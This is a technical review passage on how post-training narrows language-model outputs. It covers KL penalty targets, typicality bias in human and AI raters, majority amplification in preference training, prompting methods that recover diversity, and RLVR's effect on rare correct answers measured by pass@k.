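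Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective. With equal rewards, the collapse slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back toward its old value, so the two accounts are compatible. GX-Chen's formula describes where training with a penalty should end, and Sinha and colleagues' analysis describes how training may behave before then if the penalty is weak. Real training has a further problem, because a rare answer that appears in no sample earns no reward.

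Their correction divides each answer's reward by the answer's frequency in the current batch, which cancels the benefit of being common. They tested it on three kinds of puzzle whose valid answers are all known. Models trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers. With the correction, they found 44%, 90% and 61%. The model must still sample an answer before training can make it more likely, and the method needs a way to tell when two answers are the same.

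### Changing the penalty or changing the reward

Since reverse KL is mode-seeking, an obvious idea is to use forward KL as the penalty, KL(π_ref‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best possible model is then

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two outputs with the same reward have the same denominator, so they again keep their old ratio. Euler's proof would still be 900 times rarer than Euclid's. The mass-covering intuition fails here because only the penalty is a forward KL. The rest of the objective is still an average reward over the model's own outputs, and the combination is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL toward any fixed target.

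The forward KL penalty reduces the probability of outputs with slightly lower rewards much less than reverse KL does. For two equally likely outputs with rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β at 0.001, the formula gives probabilities of 99.5% and 0.5%. The first output becomes about 200 times as likely as the second, compared with more than 10⁴³ times under reverse KL. This gives some support to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which argues that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a way to keep pass@k from falling during training.

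In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame reverse KL and propose an approximation to forward KL. On a set of hard optimization problems, their method raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. But the method also changes the target. Within each batch, it pushes the model toward probabilities that depend only on the rewards, so equally good answers should become equally likely. Their result is therefore consistent with GX-Chen's view that the choice of target matters more than the direction of the penalty.

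GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good output. Among the good outputs in a batch, it picks the one that is most likely under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every good output y then gets the reward

R(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

The bonus for being rare exactly cancels the output's low starting probability, so all good outputs have the same probability in the new target. If Euclid's proof is the anchor and β is 0.001, the bonus for Euler's proof is only 0.007.

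When choosing between 1 and 2, many runs with MARA came close to an even split, with no loss in reward. The effects on more realistic tasks were smaller. On open-ended questions, a chat model trained with GRPO gave an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the penalty, with a margin of error of about 0.25. The answers with MARA also scored higher on a separate reward model, but a measure of how much they differed in meaning did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than a strong existing method, though some of these differences were within the variation between runs.

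MARA may still leave exceptional work rare. It gives every output above the threshold the same target probability, and adequate proofs may vastly outnumber brilliant ones. It also equalizes the probabilities of individual strings rather than kinds of output, so if Euclid's argument has many more acceptable wordings than Euler's, the model will still produce Euclid's far more often.

### Why a probability above zero is not enough

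A common argument is that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because it leaves every output possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), for example, relies on a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to prevent collapse in a model that learns to write deceptively wrong reasoning steps. The premise is correct for the ideal result of training. The exponential in the formula for π* is never zero, so any output with a positive probability under the reference model keeps a positive probability.

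But a language model's softmax already gives every output a positive probability without any penalty, and a positive probability can be as negligible as 10⁻⁴³. The penalty also does little to prevent the loss of rare outputs. Removing outputs that together make up 1% of the reference distribution adds only 0.01 nats of reverse KL, as dropping C did. With β at 0.001, this lowers the objective by 0.00001 units of reward, so even a tiny gain in average reward would outweigh it.

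A more useful guarantee would limit how far an output's probability can fall below its value in the reference model. The formula for π* does provide one. The probability of y is at least

exp[−(R_max − R(y))/β]

times its original value, where R_max is the highest reward any output can get. An output with the highest reward therefore never loses probability at the exact optimum. One that scores just 0.01 below the maximum can become 22,000 times rarer if β is 0.001. Exceptional work is safe under this objective only if the reward puts it at or extremely near the top, and human raters tend to score unfamiliar text slightly lower.

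## Preference training in Olmo 3 and the bias of human raters toward typical text

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much diversity a family of language models lost at each stage of post-training. Kirk and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Others blamed supervised fine-tuning, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Karouzos and colleagues objected that nobody had separated the effect of a training method from that of its data. They studied Olmo 3, whose developers have released the model after every stage.

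### Where Olmo 3 lost diversity

All the models had about 7 billion parameters and came from one base model, in three "lineages". The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied DPO, and finally used reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same three stages with different data. Their fine-tuning examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

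The researchers gave the models 15 tasks, including summarizing articles, programming, mathematics, writing stories and answering contested questions. For each prompt they drew 16 answers, removed any written reasoning, and compared the answers in four ways. The simplest measure counts distinct words and phrases. The main one turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distances between answers. Another converts those distances into an effective number of distinct answers, from 1 if all 16 are the same to 16 if they have nothing in common. The last uses a classifier to check whether the answers contradict or imply one another.

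The table shows how the main measure changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models, though their vocabulary often became more varied. On story writing, the Think model's word-level diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its meaning-level score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model wrote similar stories in different words, which a count of distinct strings would not have shown.

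Fine-tuning accounts for most of the lost diversity in both lineages. DPO accounts for about a third of the loss in Instruct and very little in Think. These shares depend on the order of the stages, because fine-tuning had left little diversity in the Think model for DPO to remove. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model, so its 38% loss is a 62% loss followed by a partial recovery. The 38% figure therefore doesn't measure what the broader data would have done to the base model directly.

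Diversity recovered after more fine-tuning on examples from more sources, which suggests that the data matter more than the method. Skobelev and colleagues' results also suggest this, since fine-tuning on human answers moved their models toward the human level of diversity. But nobody has yet trained Olmo 3 with the same data and different methods, or with the same method and one change to the data, so it remains uncertain how much of the effect is due to the data.

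### How much of the loss was wrong answers

A model's answers can also become less diverse because it makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all answers with the diversity of the correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. If training only removes a variety of wrong answers, diversity falls across all answers but not among the correct ones.

They estimate that narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For MBPP, another programming set, they report 38%, but their scores imply about 62%, so they probably swapped this share with the remainder. The HumanEval figure is weak evidence because the base model solved only 14% of those problems even with 16 attempts at each, which leaves few correct programs to compare.

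The base model's correct answers were not very diverse to begin with. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, about half of its answers were correct, and the correct ones amounted to only 1.7 effectively distinct answers per problem. The finished Think and Instruct models had between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. The RL-Zero models kept far more diversity overall, but some of it consisted of wrong answers, since they answered only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

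These experiments measured the loss of fairly common alternatives and provide little evidence about rare ones. A kind of answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has about a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples. The experiments also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which can exclude such answers completely.

### Why raters favour typical answers

Olmo 3 can't show how human preferences affect diversity, because most of its DPO pairs don't record human preferences. Many of the pairs come from Delta Learning, which takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. For the Instruct model, the developers added pairs that a GPT model had judged.

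Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked at human ratings. They started from findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and proposed that raters therefore favour typical text, whatever its merits. They call this "typicality bias" and model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

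Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the base model, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They tested whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating in 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a rater prefers one answer over another are e raised to the difference in reward. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A one-standard-deviation increase in typicality raised an answer's odds of being preferred by 42% to 47%.

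Raters' preferences are clearly associated with how probable an answer is, but α may not be entirely bias. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organization, and clear, well-organized text may be both more probable and more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't control for correctness in most of them.

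AI judges seem to have a similar preference, which matters for models like Olmo 3 Instruct. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), language models judging other models' answers favoured those from their own model family, and accounting for how probable the judge found each answer reduced this effect by 61%. It is unresolved whether probability itself causes the preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing as a judge.

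### How typicality bias sharpens the distribution

With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp[α log π_ref(y | x)/β] × exp[r_true(x, y)/β]

The middle factor equals π_ref(y | x) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp[r_true(x, y)/β], where γ = 1 + α/β

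The noise term drops out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Any positive α makes γ greater than one, so among equally useful answers the model follows a sharpened version of the base distribution, in which likely answers gain probability and rare ones lose it. An unbiased reward would have left the relative probabilities of these answers unchanged.

Suppose the base model makes one answer 10 times as likely as another that is equally useful. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the ratio becomes 10^6.7, or about 5 million to 1.

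The bias also increases how useful a rare answer must be to become as likely as a common one. Its true usefulness must exceed the common answer's by (α + β) times the logarithm of the ratio between their base probabilities. Suppose the rare answer starts out a million times less likely and β is 0.1. Without the bias, raters would have to prefer it 4 to 1. With α at 0.57, raters judging on usefulness alone would have to prefer it about 10,000 to 1. Weakening the KL penalty doesn't remove the effect of the bias, since the term with α remains even when β is zero.

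These numbers are only illustrative, because the data support the direction of the effect much better than its size. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token. If the fitted value applies to that average, the effective α for a 200-token answer is 200 times smaller, and the 10 to 1 ratio grows only to about 10.7 to 1.

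Zhang and colleagues' own measurements also suggest that biased preferences are not the main cause of the loss. They had the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 continue poems after each stage of its training. Its diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Fine-tuning removed 54% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 22%, a split similar to that in Olmo 3 Instruct. Typicality bias in the preference data can directly explain only the smaller loss, from DPO.

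A different process may explain the larger loss of diversity. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), models that fitted their fine-tuning data more closely produced less diverse outputs. Larger base models were more diverse than smaller ones, but became less diverse than them after post-training. If the fine-tuning examples are narrower than the base model's own distribution, a more capable model will copy that narrowness more closely.

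### How preference training amplifies majorities

Preference training can narrow outputs even if no rater cares about typicality. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, considered raters who simply disagree. If a share p of them prefers answer y to answer y′, the Bradley–Terry model gives y a reward that is higher by ln[p/(1 − p)]. The ideal result of either RLHF or DPO then satisfies

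π(y)/π(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

If the two answers are equally likely at first and 80% of raters prefer y, a β of 0.1 turns the raters' odds of 4 to 1 into 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The model then gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. A β below 0.1 would favor the majority's answer even more.

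The paper also describes a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred attempts use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. By the same formula, the trained model would use coordinates only 1.7% of the time. If only coordinates work, the trained model would have about a 16% chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts, whereas a model that kept the 40% share would almost certainly try them.

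Amplification makes a brilliant answer far more common if most raters recognize its quality, but almost eliminates it if only a few experts do, even though those experts may be right.

Slocum and colleagues' remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards variety, with a weight λ, and the other penalizes answers that are improbable under the reference model, with the usual weight β. The ideal result is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/λ) × p^(1/λ), so a larger λ stops the training from raising preferences to a high power. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this produced more varied text than DPO and reduced quality less than raising the temperature did. Quality still declined at the highest settings. One likely reason is that when β/λ is below one, it also flattens the reference distribution, which makes junk in its tail more probable along with the good rare answers.

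### Whether the missing outputs can be recovered

Researchers disagree about whether post-training erases the missing outputs or only suppresses them. A prompting method from Zhang and colleagues supports the second view. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. With this method, Tulu 3 kept 66.8% of its base model's diversity on poems after DPO, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompts. Human raters also found the results more varied. Their average score on a scale from 1 to 4 rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems.

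Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model still gives its most typical response to each prompt, but that the typical response to a request for a distribution is itself varied. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states and averaged the probabilities from ten replies. The averages were close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of training text.

Karouzos and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". But the only inference-time change they tried on the post-trained models was switching off the written reasoning of the Think models. This made little difference on most tasks, but on summaries of Reddit posts it doubled the finished model's diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, beating the human-written reference 12.5% of the time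 instead of 38.2%. So their measurements don't conflict with the results of Verbalized Sampling, although their general conclusion does.

A third group, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that the answer depends on how one asks. They told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls.

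The researchers measured errors by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for two distributions to match. Over five tasks, eight kinds of prompt that asked for one draw at a time had average errors of at least 0.43, while two that asked for a description of the distribution had errors of 0.03. The researchers had specified these target distributions themselves, so the model needed hardly any knowledge to describe them, and a test with real opinion surveys is more informative. GPT-4o's descriptions of how Americans answered had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the researchers had it answer as 100 different people and pooled the results.

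Other recent work shows the same gap. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for one travel destination produced only two airports, while one request for a distribution produced a broad range. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that the distributions of human behaviour that models stated directly tended to be more accurate than those built from repeated answers, and *CogGym* (2026) found the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the vast majority of its experiments.

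Jang and colleagues' results fit well with Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several answers at once instead of one at a time. On their survey questions, this method was about as accurate as their own, which asks for a description. They also traced the sampling failure through the training of OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model. The average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. In this model, fine-tuning and DPO raised the error by about the same amount, and the base model already sampled poorly.

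Studies disagree on whether asking for probabilities adds anything to asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues found that it did, though for jokes the difference was small (3.01 against 2.93). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did no better than a plain request for all the answers, and sometimes worse. If the second finding is right, much of the benefit may come from having earlier answers in context, which helps the model avoid repeating them. The answers in such a list needn't appear in the same proportions as in the base model's output. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that asking for several answers together raises diversity but leaves it below the base model's, which is consistent with a recovery of two thirds.

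Prompting may also stop working if training goes far enough. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. At first they could still take the other side when told to, but they increasingly failed as training continued. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed the other side. Further fine-tuning on only that identification task restored much of their ability to take the other side when told to, and left their default preference mostly unchanged. This suggests the ability was not entirely lost, although the models may have partly relearned it. The training was deliberately one-sided, unlike that of commercial models.

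Changing a model's weights can also recover diversity. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored selected layers of post-trained models to their pre-trained weights. This substantially increased diversity in creative writing, question answering and reasoning, while quality stayed high.

For fairly common alternatives, then, "suppressed" is the better description. The evidence about rare outputs is much thinner. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, the model's top choice was over a million times (more than e¹⁴) as likely as the next, even though the prompt had asked for a mixture. Restoring a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2. Verbalized Sampling lets users ask for answers whose stated probabilities fall below a threshold, and lower thresholds produced more varied text. Nobody has tested whether, or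 how often, these answers include the base model's rarest good ones.

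## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program marks each attempt right or wrong, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one, so human raters' preference for typical text can't distort the reward. In theory, this should make rare correct answers more common, because the ideal result removes wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions to each other. In practice, training often improves a model's first attempt but makes some of its rare correct answers even rarer.

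### What pass@k measures

Researchers look for such losses with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. To estimate it, researchers draw n attempts (often 256), count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts would include a correct one:

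1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

A base model might solve each of 100 problems on 5% of its attempts, while a trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained model would solve 60% of the problems and the base model about 5%. The base model would catch up at 18 attempts and solve nearly all the problems by 256, while the trained model would stay at 60%.

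Pass@k with a large k therefore shows whether a model still produces rare correct answers, but only if they aren't too rare. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts, but one with a 0.01% chance per attempt has only a 2.5% chance. Pass@k also doesn't measure how the model solved the problem. If a model stopped giving Euler's proof that there are infinitely many primes but still gave Euclid's, its pass@k would not fall.

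### Base models overtaking trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions across several model families and kinds of task. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with many attempts, typically hundreds. Six training algorithms gave similar results. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports that problems solved only by the trained model made up 0–1% of the mathematics benchmarks AIME 2024 and MATH500, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

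Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample but doesn't create new ones. Distillation, by contrast, could transfer new ways of reasoning from a teacher to the model.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) and *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) later measured the effect on the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives their scores in percent.

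| Benchmark | Base, k = 1 | Trained, k = 1 | Base, k = 256 | Trained, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, olympiad problems (Zhou) | 10.2 | 25.1 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| MATH500 (Zhou) | 34.5 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| Six mathematics benchmarks (Plyusov and colleagues) | 10.9 | 37.3 | 70.5 | 64.1 |
| Three benchmarks outside mathematics (Plyusov and colleagues) | 9.3 | 17.1 | 70.7 | 55.9 |

The reversal is real, but it varies by benchmark. The difference Zhou reports on Omni-MATH is only about as large as the variation between training runs, and on MATH500 the base model never overtakes the trained model within 256 attempts. The loss is largest on tasks unlike the training problems, which were all mathematical.

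Some of the base models' advantage may also come from lucky guesses. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses, and checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish correct reasoning from a lucky guess. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

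### How training on small groups loses rare solutions

The usual training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, often eight, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Each attempt then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.6 and each wrong attempt's is about −0.4. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

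Zhou considers a problem that the model solves with probability w. The probability that a group of eight attempts contains no correct one is (1 − w)⁸, which is 43% when w is 0.1, 92.3% when it is 0.01 and 98.4% when it is 0.002. At 0.01, the model would need 13 groups, on average, to get any reward on the problem.

Meanwhile the model is learning from easier problems. Those updates change the same weights and generally make the model more likely to do what it already tends to do, which on the hard problem is usually a wrong approach. GRPO never rewards the wrong approach on that problem, but the correct one gets no reward there either, so nothing offsets the effect of the other updates. As the correct solution becomes less likely, the first reward takes longer to arrive, and eventually the solution may be too rare to sample at all.

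A KL penalty should in theory prevent this loss, so Zhou attributes it to training on small samples. Some developers also drop the penalty. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that without it, a model that repeats one correct answer gets the same reward as one that keeps the base model's variety.

First-attempt accuracy (pass@1) barely changes when a model loses a rare solution. If a model stops producing its only correct solution to a problem, and that solution had a 1% chance on each attempt, pass@1 on that problem falls by one percentage point, but pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, falls by 92 points.

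### Which problems the model lost

To test this account, Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them. It solved "easy" problems on more than 60% of attempts, "reachable" ones on 10% to 60%, "boundary" ones on about 0.2% to 10%, and "out of reach" ones less often than that. If Zhou is right, the losses should occur mainly on boundary problems, since easy ones earn plenty of reward and the base model almost never solved the ones out of reach.

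After 1,000 updates, pass@256 on the boundary problems had fallen by 39 percentage points, and the variety of the model's answers to them, measured by entropy, was 19% of the base model's. Zhou reports that the trained model lost 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, but the paper also gives a total of only 201 lost problems across all four classes. Both figures can't be right, so the evidence about which problems were affected is stronger than the evidence about the size of the loss.

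Zhou then tried to protect the boundary problems with a "base anchor". Before training on a problem, the method draws eight attempts from the original base model. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual. If all eight are wrong, the method replaces the reward on that problem with a reverse KL penalty for moving away from the base model. About 70% of the problems got this protection.

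With the anchor, pass@256 on boundary problems stayed at about the base model's level, and the model kept 71% of its entropy there. Across all of Omni-MATH, the anchor raised pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0% and pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0%. Zhou also tried simpler remedies, once each. A KL penalty on every problem raised pass@256 to 70.3% but lowered pass@1 to 23.8%. Leaving the protected problems out of training raised pass@256 to 70.5% and pass@1 to 26.7%, which were smaller gains than with the anchor.

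Stopping early also helped. Pass@1 was 25.0% after both 300 and 1,000 updates, but pass@256 was about two points higher after 300. The last 700 updates seem to have lost rare solutions without improving pass@1. The anchor can't bring back solutions that training has made too rare to sample, because it compares the two models only on text that the trained model generates.

### Losing a rare kind of correct answer

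Plyusov and colleagues studied a loss that can occur even on problems the model often solves. Let μ be the chance that an attempt is correct and τ the chance that it is correct in some particular rare way. With groups of N attempts, the chance that the model learns from a group that doesn't include the rare kind is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The first term is the chance that the rare kind is absent. The other two terms subtract the groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, from which the model learns nothing.

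Suppose a model proves that there are infinitely many primes on half its attempts, and uses Euler's proof on 1% of all attempts. With groups of two attempts, the chance of an update that misses Euler's proof is 49%. It rises to 92% with groups of eight, then falls to 72% with groups of 32 and 28% with groups of 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare proof. When an update misses Euler's proof, the proofs that appeared gain probability, and some of that probability can come from Euler's. The model can then become more accurate while the rare proof disappears.

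The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B. Average pass@256 on mathematics was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. They also collected correct solutions that were improbable under the base model and measured how much training reduced their probability. The reduction was smallest with groups of two and largest with groups of eight. This is more direct evidence about rare outputs than pass@k, which can't detect the loss of one correct solution if another remains.

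Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of the group that is correct)^γ

with γ usually set to 0.5. A group with seven correct attempts out of eight then has about a third of its normal influence, while a group with one correct attempt keeps 94%. This weakens the updates on problems the model already solves easily, which are the ones most likely to sharpen it.

With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% and its pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. It improved average pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods. But 70.3% only matches the base model's 70.5%, and outside mathematics the model remained seven points below the base. Ordinary GRPO with groups of two did better on mathematics, reaching 75.0%, and CISPO, a related training method, reached 73.2% with groups of eight and no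 correction. Both beat the base model on mathematics at k = 1 and at k = 256, so RLVR doesn't inevitably cause a loss at large k, at least up to 256 attempts.

### Whether every gain has a price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that it is inevitable once k is large enough. The argument is a theorem about a simplified model, in which a solver picks one of several strategies and uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. If wⱼ is the share of attempts that use strategy j, and qₓⱼ is the chance that it solves problem x, the chance of solving x is

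pₓ = Σⱼ wⱼ qₓⱼ

Training multiplies each strategy's share by a factor that grows exponentially with its average success over all problems, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

For example, suppose coordinates solve 90 of 100 geometry problems and classical constructions solve the other 10. A model that uses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. If training makes it use coordinates 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to about 89%, but the chance of solving each of the other 10 problems falls from 50% to 1%.

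Liu's first assumption is that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, as in this example. Any change that raises pass@1 must then take probability from some strategy, which makes the problems that depend on it harder. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the *best* on some problem, because a good all-round strategy could then replace several specialized ones without making any problem harder.

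Liu needs a second assumption to show that the base model must eventually overtake the trained model. The assumption is that only strategies with below-average success can solve the base model's hardest problems. Training then makes those problems even harder for the model, and they determine the score at large k. If a more successful strategy also works on the hardest problems, the curves do not have to cross.

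The paper's abstract goes further and claims that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". The theorems don't establish that for language models, because the simplified model has a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. It can't learn a new strategy or carry out an existing one more reliably. Liu trained no models, and the main empirical support is Zhou's Omni-MATH curve, where the base model overtakes the model trained with reinforcement learning between 64 and 256 attempts.

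### Trained models that stay ahead

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of a trained model staying ahead. The task was to turn the description of a programming problem into a formal specification in the proof-checking language Lean, stating precisely which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. Wang, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,500 examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 13,637 further tasks.

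On 300 test problems, reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7%. Even with 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved only 85.7%, less than the 88.2% the final model solved with eight. Within 256 attempts, the final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this, because a specification has to pass many tests and a review by other language models. Experts checked 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90.

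However, the comparison is with the fine-tuned model, not the original. Fine-tuning can itself remove a lot of variety, as it did in Olmo 3, so these results don't show that the final model kept every rare solution of the original.

The evidence on prolonged training is less clear. Yang notes that the developers of ProRL reported in 2025 that much longer reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's own study included a successor, ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps, among 20 released models. It compared each with the model its developers had started from, using eight attempts per problem, and divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

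change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the length limit, and reliability is the gain from getting finished answers right more often. Reach is the trained model's success on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's success on problems where the trained model finished all eight and got every one wrong.

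At tight length limits, 82% of the change came from models finishing their answers. The starting models had often hit the limit before finishing, and many solved the same problems when Yang raised it. With enough space, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems the starting models could already solve. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five held up as real new successes. In one batch of 121, the starting models solved 87 when they had 56 more attempts.

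Yang also looked for the step that let the trained model correctly answer problems the starting model got wrong. In all 26 cases with a clear decisive step, the starting model had written that step in at least one of its attempts, but often failed to follow it through. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that the starting model already had the ability. It also conflicts with Liu's simplified model, in which training can't make a strategy more reliable.

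ProRL v2 accounted for two of the five real successes, which weakly supports its developers' claim. But on physics, its entire gain at its usual length limit came from finishing more answers, and across the 16 models with known training lengths, longer training barely predicted greater reach.

Yang also found little loss. In 5,400 comparisons on physics problems, only the trained model solved the problem 392 times and only the starting model solved it 457 times. Chance explains many of the cases in both groups.

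### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from k, the number of attempts per problem. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt has less than an 8% chance of appearing in eight attempts, so Yang's study could hardly have detected the losses that Zhou found on boundary problems. A model that stays ahead at 256 attempts might also fall behind at 10,000.

The strength of the starting model also matters, because training can't add much when the base model already solves 96% of MATH500 problems within 256 attempts. But the starting model's strength doesn't explain the specification result. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model solved 18.7% of problems on the first attempt and 85.7% within 256, so it had many rare successes to lose, much like Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH. After reinforcement learning, it failed on only one of the problems it had solved before.

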